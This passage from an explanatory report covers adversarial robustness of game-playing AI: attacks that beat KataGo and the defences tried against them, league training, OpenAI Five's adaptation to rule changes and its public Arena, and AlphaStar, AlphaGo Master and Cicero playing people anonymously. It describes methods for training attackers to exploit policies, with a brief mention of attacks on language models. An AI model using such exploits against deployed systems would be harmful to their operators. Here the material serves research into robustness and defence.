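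Wang and colleagues could play a million training games because they had a frozen copy of an open Go program. Attackers could rarely practice that much against real targets outside Go. But once the team had found the weakness, a person could exploit it in programs the team had no copy of.

### Three defences

Such a problem should be relatively easy to fix in Go, because the rules are fixed, an attacker can do little except place a stone, and the defenders know what the attack looks like. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The table compares the results with those of attacks on the original KataGo.

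| Program under attack | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| | | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-built positions | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more hand-built positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker from the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
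| | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| | | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

#### Hand-built positions

KataGo's developer introduced the first defence in December 2022. He started 0.08% of its self-play games, and later a few tenths of a per cent, from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. This trained KataGo on situations that self-play would otherwise rarely have reached. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version that used only 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same version with 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

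Tseng and colleagues found that later versions, with more than twice as much of this training, were also vulnerable. One new attack, called the *gift attack*, did not involve rings. It gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo would normally capture one stone in return, but the rules forbid that here because it would repeat an earlier position. The exchange rescues a group of the attacker's stones that should have died. Training this attacker took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo, though the attack worked less well against deeper search.

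The project's web page *Positional adversarial training* describes Pelrine's attempts to copy the new attacks by hand. He managed the gift attack only when KataGo used a single visit. He failed more than 20 times with one cyclic variant before he beat the December 2023 version with 512 visits. The defence therefore made some attacks harder for a person to carry out. A later variant with a larger ring was easier, and he beat the same version with 4,096 visits after only two failures.

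#### Repeated attack and defence

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The final version won most of its games against the attackers from all the previous rounds, but it occasionally lost to some of them, even though they were weak players with a single plan.

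They then trained a final attacker using 26% as much computing power as the program's whole training, and it beat this version 90% of the time. They do not specify how much search KataGo used for the 90% figure, but it was probably less than 65,536 visits, since the attacker won 42% at that level. A separate attacker, which had not taken part in the nine rounds, won 81% of games at 512 visits after training with less than 5% of the program's computing power. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and more training did not help much. The original attacker had moved quickly from low to high search levels, so the nine rounds seem to have made deep search a better protection.

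All the attackers from the nine rounds used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. A person would find each version about equally easy to stop. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general rule that a ring with no empty points left next to it is lost.

#### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other vulnerable programs use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring areas of the board. A ring can stretch across much of the board, so such a network might learn a local rule that fails on large rings. A vision transformer can compare distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one by self-play to about the level of the best human players, and it won two of three games against professionals. It still lost 78% of games to an adapted cyclic attacker.

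This result shows that convolution is not necessary for the weakness. It is weak evidence of how little computing power an attack on a transformer needs, because the attack started from the original attacker, which had taken about four times as much computing power to train as the transformer itself. Without any adaptation, the original attacker still won 2.5% of games against the transformer with 512 visits, so the two kinds of network seem to share part of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, since practice against an identical opponent may discourage exploration.

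Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games from the original attack, what they call attack probability was 70% for a purely convolutional network and 24% for the mixed one. However, these were old attacks, which the other defences also stopped. Those defences failed against newly trained attackers, and nobody trained a new attacker against this network.

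Their comparison also complicates the case against self-play. For full-sized Go, both networks learned from a million games between strong human players, but the convolutional one was still highly vulnerable. People rarely build such rings either, so the lack of examples may matter more than whether the training games come from people or self-play.

### League training

*League training* is meant to supply the missing opponents automatically. DeepMind used it for AlphaStar, whose 12 agents had different roles. The goal was to make the three main agents strong, one for each of StarCraft II's playable races. They played against themselves and against saved versions of all the agents, and more often faced the opponents that were hardest for them.

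The other nine were *exploiters*. Three of them trained against the current main agents and only had to beat those agents, even with strategies that would fail against any others. The other six looked for weaknesses across the whole league. The system periodically reset exploiters to the policy learned from human games so that they would look for new weaknesses instead of refining an old strategy.

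In rock-paper-scissors, an exploiter facing the rock-heavy player would learn to play paper. The main agent would respond with more scissors, and a new exploiter would learn to play rock. In ordinary self-play the main agent might then go back to playing mostly rock, but the league has saved the paper player, which would beat it. Once the league contains one player that always chooses rock, one that always chooses paper and one that always chooses scissors, only an equal mix avoids losing to any of them on average.

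A league can do this only if its exploiters find the relevant weaknesses. They usually have the same kind of network and learning algorithm as the main agents, so they may miss the same plans. The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go resembled a simple league with a single line of attackers, each developed from the last. They produced many rings but no gift attack. A league with more independent attackers might do better, and in drone racing a varied league helped policies cope with larger groups of opponents. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both suggest such methods for Go, but neither group tested them. AlphaStar's public matches were against people, so they do not show how it would do against an attacker with a frozen copy of it.

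Other researchers have looked for more varied attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that attackers of language models find a wider range of attacks when they train against many models at once, because they search for each model's particular weakness instead of relying on one attack that works on every model. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for situations a policy handles badly, without training an attacker. A related method, MAESTRO, chooses opponents and environments together, since an opponent may be dangerous only in certain environments.

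Another alternative is to aim directly at a Nash equilibrium. Programs using one such method, counterfactual regret minimisation, have beaten professional poker players. Another method has been scaled up to Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and more possible games than Go. An approximate equilibrium can still have serious weaknesses in rare situations, so these programs would need the same kind of attack test.

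### Can more varied training remove the flaws?

A contributor to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online discussion of the attack, described two possibilities. KataGo may have almost the right concepts, with one or two bugs that more training could remove, or it may have so many errors that a new attacker can always find another.

Some of the evidence favours the first view. Any fixed attack is easy to stop, and most of the new attacks are variants of one idea. Defence also increases the compute an attacker needs. An attacker needed about 750 processor-days to win 65% of games at 4,096 visits against the original KataGo with the passing rule added. The attacker had used about 3,400 processor-days in total to win 47% against the May 2023 version. Changing less than 0.1% of KataGo's self-play games had at least quadrupled the compute the attack needed. Wang and colleagues think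 it plausible that much more training of this kind could make the compute needed to exploit KataGo prohibitive.

The evidence so far better supports the second view. New attackers beat every defence that Tseng and colleagues tested, usually using a fraction of the defender's computing power. The number of possible variants is also enormous, because rings can differ in size, shape, the stones inside them and the number of empty points around them. If each variant needs its own training examples, defenders will run out of computing power long before they have covered them all. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, so more efficient ways to generate attacks would help the defence directly. Tseng and colleagues also call for training methods that generalise from a few attacks to the whole family, which neither of their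 adversarial training methods did.

It is too early to conclude that such flaws are unavoidable, because the defences used limited compute and the most varied forms of training remain untested in Go. But a policy's victories over past attackers are poor evidence that it will beat the next one. A more useful measure is the compute needed to train a new attacker that beats the policy at the search level it will use in practice.

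All these attackers had the advantage of facing a policy that did not change. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a policy during use, while attackers are still trying to learn its weaknesses. But Gleave and colleagues point out that operators of safety-critical systems usually freeze a policy after testing it, because further training could introduce new faults.

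## What happens when the rules and the other players keep changing?

A frozen policy can become outdated even if nobody attacks it, because software updates, new equipment and new opponents all change the situations it faces. Retraining can correct for this only if it keeps pace with the changes, which the policy itself sometimes causes. OpenAI Five, a program that plays Dota 2, is a useful test case because the game's rules changed several times while it trained, and thousands of people then spent four days trying to beat it.

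### Three kinds of change

Some changes happen regardless of what the policy does. Valve regularly updates its game Dota 2, and a business may replace the servers a program is defending. Some of the policy's experience is then based on rules that no longer apply. Version 7.20 of Dota 2 changed the character Lich so much that OpenAI stopped using him. Much of what OpenAI's program had learned about other characters was probably still correct, but it had to play new games to find out which parts.

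The mix of opponents can also change even if each opponent behaves as before. In McFadden and colleagues' tests, one network defender scored an average of −19 against a familiar attacker and −104 against an unfamiliar one. If the familiar attacker's share of attacks fell from 90% to 50%, with the unfamiliar attacker making the rest, the defender's average would drop from −27.5 to −61.5. An operator who has records of both attackers and can tell them apart only has to reweight the records, but reweighting can't help with an attacker who doesn't appear in them.

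Other changes are reactions to the policy. If a bank's fraud detector blocks large transfers, thieves may switch to many small ones, a change the bank's earlier records cannot show. The policy's score is J(π, E(π), O(π)), so replacing the policy π can also change the environment E and the opponents O.

### Policies that alter their own environment

*Performative reinforcement learning* studies this last problem. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, let both the reward function and the transition rule depend on the policy in use. Let V(π′; π) be the return of policy π′ in an environment that has adjusted to policy π. They distinguish two goals:

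- A *performatively optimal* policy has the highest V(π; π), which is its return after the environment has adjusted to it.
- A *performatively stable* policy is the best available reply to the environment that it has itself produced, so V(π; π) ≥ V(π′; π) for every π′.

A policy can be stable without being optimal. Mandal and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, which we can read as a railway deciding whether to inspect tickets. If the railway inspects with probability θ, each inspection earns 0.5 − εθ, because fewer passengers travel without a ticket and pay fines. Each train without an inspection earns 0.5 + εθ, because more passengers have bought tickets. With ε = 0.2, the rewards are:

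| Share of trains inspected | Reward with inspection | Reward without | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 25% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.500 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.300 |

Inspecting a quarter of trains is optimal. But records collected at that rate show that trains without an inspection earn more, so a policy retrained on those records would stop inspecting. Passengers would stop buying tickets, and average earnings would fall to 0.5. Inspecting and not inspecting would then earn the same, so further retraining would not improve the policy, and the railway would be left with a worse one than it started with.

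Repeated retraining may not settle. Mandal and colleagues prove that it reaches a stable policy if the environment responds mildly enough and the training objective includes a penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. Their condition is very strict for policies that plan far ahead. With the same penalty, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the largest permitted response 10,000 times smaller. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may also settle when it isn't met.

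Hostile opponents often respond abruptly. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who shifts from slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper changes the opponent's best reply from always playing paper to always playing scissors. Retraining against each new reply can then cycle through the same strategies, as in naive self-play. The experiments in Mandal and colleagues' paper used a small grid world in which the second agent responded smoothly, so they do not test this case.

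Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) considers environments that take time to adjust, and its algorithm learns from data collected over several deployments. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that earlier methods all aimed for stable policies, and seeks the optimal one instead.

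There is some evidence of such effects outside games. Mandal and colleagues cite studies in which recommender systems changed who used a platform and how they used it. But those users were not opponents, and most had no reason to make the system fail.

### How long a retrained policy stays current

Suppose conditions change every 14 days, and collecting new data and retraining take 10 days. The updated policy is then current for only 4 days in every 14, or 29% of the time. This is a maximum, because it assumes the operator notices each change at once. If retraining took 5 days, the figure would be 64%. If it took 14 days or more, the policy would never be current.

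An outdated policy may still work well if the change was small. Faster retraining helps less when opponents are reacting to the policy, because they also react to each new version. If they need d days to find a weakness and the operator needs 10 days to fix it, the policy has no known weaknesses for d/(d + 10) of the time, which is half the time if d is 10 and 9% if d is 1.

The 14-day interval is realistic for Dota 2, which OpenAI noted in June 2018 was updated about once every two weeks. Most updates were minor, but Berner and colleagues list three major ones during OpenAI Five's training: version 7.19 in August 2018, 7.20 in December and 7.21 the following April. The program switched to version 7.21d eight days before it played OG, the world champions.

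### How OpenAI Five kept up with new versions

OpenAI's engineers also kept changing the program itself. They enlarged its network, gave it new observations and let it control actions that fixed scripts had previously handled. Such changes can alter the number of inputs or connections, so the old parameters no longer fit. More than twenty times in ten months, the engineers used a set of techniques they called *surgery* to transfer the parameters to the changed network without losing skill.

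Suppose one layer of the network computes y = W₁x + B₁ and the next computes z = W₂y + B₂, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights. To add units to the first layer, the engineers gave the new units random incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero:

Ŵ₂ = [W₂ 0].

The next layer multiplies the new units' outputs by zero, so z is unchanged and the program plays the same moves as before. Training then changes those zeros if the new units prove useful. New observations also start with zero weights, so they have no effect until training changes those weights.

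This method could not double the size of the program's memory, because a memory unit's output feeds back into the memory at the next step. If all the new weights had started at zero, the new units would have stayed identical, so the engineers used random values too small to noticeably reduce the program's skill. Surgery also made it hard to remove anything, so the network kept some obsolete inputs, fixed at constant values.

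After a rule change, the program needs practice as well as a compatible network. For some new versions of Dota 2, the engineers switched the training games straight to the new version, and the old policy played well enough to adapt. Where possible, they introduced a change in a small share of games and gradually raised the share to 100%. They learned to do this after giving the program control of "buyback", which lets a player pay to revive a dead character immediately. The program used it badly at first, and then began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which both sides used it badly. If the program's rating dropped while they were raising the share, the engineers went back and tried again more slowly.

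OpenAI Five lost both its games at the 2018 world championship, shortly after a rule change affecting the couriers that deliver items to players. OpenAI did not believe the change caused the losses, and thought the program needed more training, bug fixes and fewer scripted parts. The program seems to have been able to handle new rules because it could practise under them so much. At its average rate of 250 years of play per day, eight days would have given it 2,000 years of experience with version 7.21d of the game. A company whose attackers change their methods cannot gather that much experience of real attacks in so short a time.

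#### What retraining from scratch showed

Berner and colleagues later trained an agent called Rerun from scratch, which took two months. At that rate, starting again after each of twenty major changes would have taken 40 months, although they would probably have made fewer changes if each one had meant starting again. With changes arriving every week or two, an agent trained from scratch would always have been out of date.

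However, surgery probably limited how well OpenAI Five learned to play. It stopped improving at a lower level than Rerun, which was still getting better when training stopped. But Rerun also benefited from ten months of lessons about how to train such an agent, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of surgery.

The order of changes mattered too. An item called Divine Rapier caused Rerun's skill to spiral downward until the researchers banned it. OpenAI Five, which first encountered the item late in training, had no such trouble. Berner and colleagues suspect this was because its five characters were by then sharing all their rewards.

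#### A smaller game than people play

OpenAI Five could play only 17 of Dota 2's 117 characters, and its matches excluded items that let a player control several units at once. Scripts also controlled item purchases and the courier.

In short tests that covered only early training, training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17, and Berner and colleagues suggest that a larger set would have been feasible. But when OpenAI spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, the system's play with the new heroes reached roughly the top 5% of players and was not improving fast enough to reach professional level before the match with OG.

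Even within the permitted set, the choice of heroes could decide a game. In August 2018, OpenAI Five won two games against a strong human team. The audience was then allowed to choose its heroes for a third game and deliberately picked a bad combination. The program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before play began, and it lost (OpenAI, 2018).

### Four days against the public

OpenAI already knew that people could find weaknesses that its training had missed. In 2017 it built a program for one-on-one Dota 2, and a professional beat it by buying an unusual item early. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) explains that the team added this purchase to the program's training, and three days later the program beat a top player 6–0, who called it unbeatable. But visitors to a tournament found three kinds of exploit in more than 1,000 games against it. In one, the player led a growing crowd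 of the program's soldiers around the map until the program's undefended tower fell.

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI ran a similar test of OpenAI Five, called the Arena, in which 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against the program. It won 7,215 and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. Human players abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Berner and colleagues counted these as wins because people often leave when they are losing, though a few may have left for technical reasons. Without the abandoned games, the record is 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or 99.0%.

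#### Did a few teams cause most of the losses?

One team won ten games in a row, which accounted for almost a quarter of all the losses. Even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win a given set of ten games only about once in 1,000 attempts. The team had very probably found something that worked, although it may have played many games and so had more chances for a lucky streak.

Sources disagree on how many teams won. Berner and colleagues report that 29 teams won at least once, which leaves 13 of the 42 wins as repeats, nine of them by the ten-win team. Player.One (2019) counted only 22 winning teams, which would leave 20 repeat wins. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* lists four teams with two wins in a row, three with three and one with ten. If these were eight separate teams, they won 27 games between them. The remaining 15 wins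 are enough for the other 14 teams if 22 teams won, but not for the other 21 if 29 did.

Between 31% and 48% of the program's losses were to teams that had already beaten it, so most were to teams beating it for the first time. ONE Esports reported that players discussed the program's weaknesses on Reddit and Discord, so different teams may still have used the same methods.

ONE Esports also describes how the ten-win team played. Dota 2's map has three lanes, along which computer-controlled soldiers march towards each base. The team attacked along the lanes and avoided large fights, where OpenAI Five was strong. It killed the program's soldiers before they reached the team's base, because buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy soldiers are nearby. It also used invisibility to escape and to attack buildings, and bought items that damage buildings. The program was slow to defend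 its main building.

PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* had described the problem with invisibility in August 2018. About eight months of further training made the program far stronger without removing this weakness. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's technology chief, said that the program could still learn to handle invisibility but that training would not fix its scripted parts. But before the Arena opened, OpenAI had announced that it was retiring the program from competition, and it described the Arena as the program's final test.

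#### Did the program learn during the Arena?

WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched off learning, so every team faced the same version. Packt Hub (2019) claims the program was learning continually, but gives no evidence. OpenAI's training run continued until 22 April, so newer versions existed, but this does not show that the Arena used them.

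The evidence that people improved over the four days is only slight. Their first win came in game 459. If the program had the same 0.58% chance of losing every game, it would have had about a 7% chance of getting that far unbeaten.

Brockman considered the Arena encouraging because nobody had found an exploit that was easy to carry out. That is a fair reading of the 99% win rate, which shows that OpenAI Five was much harder to exploit than the one-on-one program. But the Arena lasted only four days, and its players had no private copy to practise against, unlike KataGo's attackers.

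### Networks that gradually stop learning

If OpenAI Five had stayed in use, its developers could have kept training it on each new strategy, an approach called *continual learning*. But a network that has trained for a long time can become worse at learning from new data, a problem called *loss of plasticity*. Forgetting is a different problem, in which training on new situations erases skill in old ones. OpenAI Five played against its past versions partly to avoid forgetting how to beat them. This practice preserves old skills but doesn't ensure that the network can learn new ones.

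*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes two forms of plasticity loss. A network may fail to fit new data, or it may fit the data but do poorly on examples it hasn't seen. Reinforcement learning is prone to this even when the environment stays the same, because the agent encounters different situations as its policy improves. *AltNet* (2025) cites research in which networks gradually got worse at fitting changing targets within a single task.

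The exact cause of a network's declining ability to learn is unknown, according to *AltNet*, but several changes tend to accompany it. Weights often grow during training, so the same adjustment has less effect. A step of 0.01 changes a weight of 1 by 1%, but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%. Some neurons stop responding to any input, and in many networks these neurons receive no further corrections. The network's error can also start to respond to weight changes in ways that make learning harder.

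Researchers have developed remedies for each of these:

- Regularisation adds a penalty during training, for example for large weights.
- Raising the learning rate again makes each adjustment larger. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* found that this can restore much of a network's early ability to learn new features.
- Methods such as Continual Backprop and ReDo reset only the neurons that contribute little or have become inactive.
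- Other methods reset entire networks. This would normally destroy the policy's skill, so Reset Deep Ensembles keeps several networks and resets one at a time.

Remedies for plasticity loss do not always combine well. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained agents on three simulated control tasks and added noise to their observations and actions. Methods that preserve plasticity made learning more reliable on the two harder tasks, and their advantage grew as observations became noisier. But resets combined with layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network on a similar scale, did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise. In the hardest noisy settings, learning failed mostly because the agents' estimates of future reward became unstable, rather than because of plasticity loss.

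*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that the amount of randomness in a policy's actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses when trained with PPO, the algorithm used to train OpenAI Five. The policies in the study chose from a continuous range of actions, whereas OpenAI Five chose from a list, so the result may not carry over directly.

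Loss of plasticity could help explain why OpenAI Five stopped improving at a lower level than Rerun, but there is no direct evidence for this. *AltNet* uses performance as a stand-in because researchers have no direct way to measure plasticity. Many other things could also have limited OpenAI Five's improvement.

The speed of change also matters. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that most experiments exaggerate plasticity loss by switching abruptly from one task to another. Blending the old task into the new one greatly reduced that loss, even when the underlying change was abrupt. OpenAI's engineers had similarly raised the share of games with a new feature gradually. Developers can control the mix of games in a simulator, but they can't make real opponents introduce a new attack slowly. A policy that trains on a gradual mixture also remains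 vulnerable to the attack until training ends.

### Adapting without retraining

A policy with memory can also adapt while its weights stay fixed, by using what has happened so far to infer which rules or opponents it is facing. One form of *meta-learning*, or learning to learn, trains a policy to do this across many different tasks. Another looks for starting weights that need only a few updates to suit a new task. Both can work much faster than ordinary retraining, provided the new task resembles those in training.

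Rock-paper-scissors shows why this condition matters. Suppose a policy trains against two types of opponent. One plays rock half the time, the other plays paper half the time, and each splits the rest equally between the other two moves. The policy learns to count its opponent's moves. Each rock doubles the odds that it faces the rock-heavy type, and each paper halves them. After five rocks and two papers, the odds are 8 to 1, so the policy plays paper, which earns 0.25 per game on average if the opponent is the rock-heavy type.

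Now the policy meets an opponent who plays scissors half the time. Scissors was equally common for both types in training, so the policy learned to ignore it. It switches between paper and scissors as the opponent's counts of rock and paper change. On average, paper loses 0.25 per game and scissors breaks even. Rock would win 0.25, but the policy never plays it because it was never the best choice in training. A longer match does not help, because the policy learned only to tell those two types apart.

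OpenAI Five had some of the features needed for fast adaptation. Its network had a memory, and training varied the heroes, their items and their starting strength. It could also play alongside human teammates, although it had trained only with copies of itself. But adapting within a game is not enough against a team that repeats a winning plan across games. If a policy's memory resets before each game, it cannot remember the plan from earlier games.

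People carry lessons from one game to the next. After losing to OpenAI Five, OG's captain, N0tail, said in an interview quoted by Alex Irpan that his team would surely win at least one game in five, and would win very reliably if it could play 50. Nobody tested this prediction with OG. To learn this way, a policy would need memory that lasts across games and training against opponents who change their plans between games. Its success would still depend on those plans being similar to the ones it later faces.

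## Can a policy be deployed without opponents noticing it?

Opponents who don't know that they are facing a program have little reason to change how they play. Developers have entered at least three strong game-playing systems anonymously on public servers, with mixed results. StarCraft II players identified AlphaStar's accounts after about 50 games. Go players suspected that a winning player called Master was a program, but disagreed about whose it was. Cicero, which negotiates with people in the board game Diplomacy, played 40 games, and only one player voiced a suspicion that it was a program.

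### What secrecy gains and what it costs

In the earlier notation, secrecy keeps O from becoming O(π), because opponents cannot prepare for a policy they don't know about. Opponents who know which player is the program can also target it before anyone finds a weakness in it. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a version of Diplomacy that allowed no messages. Several players said they had tried to identify the program so that they could attack it, though they often failed.

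Secrecy limits how much a policy can learn, because a policy that poses as one player can play only about as often as one player. OpenAI Five's open Arena produced 7,257 games in four days, while AlphaStar's whole anonymous trial produced 360. The policy also can't experiment freely, because even one action that ordinary players never take may reveal it.

Staying close to ordinary play can also rule out better strategies, but it does not always weaken a policy. During reinforcement learning, AlphaStar was penalized for choosing differently from a network that imitated people. DeepMind added the penalty to help AlphaStar explore and cope with human strategies, rather than to disguise it. In a smaller experiment by Vinyals and colleagues, the penalty raised the skill rating of an agent that had started from human play from 1,020 to 1,400. Staying close to human play helps while a policy still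 has much to learn from people, but limits it once it could do better by playing differently.

### AlphaStar's anonymous trial

In July 2019, StarCraft II players in Europe could opt in to possible matches against AlphaStar on the ladder, the game's ranked matchmaking system, and most did. Blizzard Entertainment's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* explains that players would not know which matches involved AlphaStar, because DeepMind wanted to test it against their usual mix of strategies under consistent conditions. The results counted towards players' ratings, which gave them a reason to play seriously. AlphaStar also received no information about who its opponents were.

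The secrecy was only partial, since players knew that AlphaStar was somewhere on the ladder. Blizzard also announced that AlphaStar would not learn from these games. The lack of learning kept each version fixed while DeepMind measured it, but AlphaStar could not improve by playing some of the strongest human opponents it ever met.

DeepMind tested three versions, each made up of one agent for each of the game's three races:

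| Version | Games | Standing among ranked players |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human games only | 90 | Top 16% |
| After 27 days of league training | 180 | Top 0.5% |
| After 44 days of league training | 90 | Top 0.2% |

Blizzard changed the ladder's selection of maps a few weeks before the test. DeepMind did not retrain AlphaStar and had it play only on the four maps that remained from the old selection. Human players can also exclude some maps, but the trial did not test how AlphaStar would cope with new ones.

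#### How players recognised it

After 50 games, some players noticed that three accounts had played the same number of games over a similar period, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. Recordings of the matches also showed actions that would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, for a person.

*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) describes other clues. Skilled players assign keys to groups of units so that they can select them quickly, but the suspected accounts never did. They also trapped themselves inside their own bases with badly placed buildings and kept using tactics that were failing. Lowko, a Dutch player, noticed odd behaviour near the end of a match he won, such as his opponent lifting its buildings into the air when it had clearly lost, and he found much more when he watched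 the recording. Korzekwa found no clear evidence that anyone had recognised AlphaStar during a match, so most opponents probably played normally even if they became suspicious afterwards.

To keep the second version secret, DeepMind stopped testing it after 60 games with each race, while its ratings were still rising, which directly limited the measurement. Vinyals (2019), in *Reporting Summary*, records that Blizzard and professional players considered 60 games enough to estimate a new professional's rating to within 50 points. DeepMind used several accounts for the final version.

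#### How strong was it?

The final version won 61 of its 90 games against high-ranked players. *AlphaStar reaches GM in all three races* (2019), an online discussion, lists 25 wins in 30 games as Protoss and 18 in 30 each as Terran and Zerg. All three agents reached Grandmaster level, which comprises the top 200 players in a region, and ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players in Europe.

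The 68% win rate depends on how the matchmaking system chose opponents. DeepMind gave the final version's accounts starting ratings based on the second version's results, so the system initially looked for opponents who suited a weaker player. The ratings DeepMind calculated from the games correct for this by accounting for each opponent's strength. They were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg.

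Under Blizzard's model, a player rated r beats a player rated s with a probability of about

Φ((r − s)/568),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Dario Wünsch, a professional known as TLO who advised DeepMind, had an average rating of 6,336. The formula gives AlphaStar about a 46% chance of beating him as Protoss, 31% as Terran and 19% as Zerg. It was therefore a match for some professionals with its best race, but not clearly better than them. Alex Irpan had expected it to beat everyone in blind games, and Irpan (2019), in *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, calls his forecast "rather decidedly wrong".

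### MaNa's win against an opponent he knew

A professional had beaten AlphaStar in public six months before the trial. In December 2018, an early version had won five games against TLO, who was not playing his usual race, and five against Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa. The players faced a different agent from the league in each game, so a weakness they found in one game might not have helped them in the next.

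MaNa played another new agent live on 24 January 2019. He knew he was facing AlphaStar and had had five weeks to think about his earlier defeats. He repeatedly lured its army back to defend, and it made the same mistake each time, according to Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019). *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) adds that the agent relied on a large army of one unit type, the Stalker. MaNa scouted carefully and built a force of Immortals to defeat it.

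Preparation may not have been the main reason for MaNa's win. The earlier agents could see everything visible to their units across the whole map at once, while this one had to move a camera around as people do and had trained for only seven days. Korzekwa suspects that these two handicaps mattered most, and notes that agents with about that much training had lost 94% of their practice games to the agents that beat MaNa. But DeepMind had rated the new agent above 7,000 in its internal tests, almost as high as a version without the camera restriction. One game can't settle why he won, but it does show that an agent rated highly against other agents can still make a mistake that a person can provoke repeatedly.

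The anonymous trial estimated AlphaStar's average result against the players it was likely to meet on the ladder, and was not designed to find such mistakes. That average is the right measure for a ranking, but Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the trial did not directly measure how easily opponents could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. The final version played only 90 games, split between three races and several accounts, so nobody could practise against it for long.

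Some comments suggest that preparation would have helped AlphaStar's opponents. A contributor to the online discussion listed weaknesses that "players who know what they are up against" could exploit, including AlphaStar's defence against air attacks and its late-game play. In October 2019, MaNa said he could still spot some weaknesses in the final version. Dave Churchill, who researches StarCraft programs, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before.

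To measure the effect of secrecy, researchers would need to test the same version twice, once anonymously and once against opponents who knew what they faced and could play it many times. Vinyals and colleagues report only the anonymous test. AlphaStar played openly at Blizzard's BlizzCon convention in November 2019, according to Digital Trends' *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google’s DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II*, but a two-day event gives visitors little time to study an opponent.

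### Master: opponents suspected a program but could not beat it

In the last days of 2016, an unknown player began beating top professionals on two Go servers, using the names Master and Magister. *Mysterious Tygem user Master(P) turns out to be AlphaGo* (Bambusch, 2017) counts 41 wins by the end of the year and 60 by 4 January, with no losses. One other game reportedly ended in a tie because the opponent's connection failed. The player identified itself as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, just before the 60th win, according to China Daily's *Secret identity of Go 'master' revealed* (2017).

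Suspicion that Master was a program grew with each win. Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players* reports that some people suspected AlphaGo, while many thought another team might have built it, since researchers in China and South Korea were working on similar programs. According to Kotaku Australia (2017), people doubted it was Google's program because AlphaGo's earlier match against the champion Lee Sedol had been so public.

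Suspicion did not help the professionals beat Master. After losing, Gu Li offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) to anyone who could beat it, and nobody did. So secrecy seems to have contributed little to Master's success, at least over so short a period. The games were also fast, which favours a computer.

Master's sixty wins in a row are strong evidence about ordinary play. If the games were independent and equally difficult, the 95% upper limit on its chance of losing any one game was about 5%. But the professionals had only days to look for a weakness, and unlike KataGo's attackers, they had no frozen copy to practise against.

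Master was an improved version of AlphaGo, which first learned to imitate human games, then improved through reinforcement learning by playing against itself, and used search to choose its moves. Master was free to depart from human style, and Go players found many of its moves new and surprising. It was a strong player, but those moves and its unbroken run of wins made it easy to notice.

### Cicero: 40 games among people

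In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory. They negotiate privately in pairs, then all reveal their moves at once, and nobody has to keep a promise. Meta's Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league from 19 August to 13 October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

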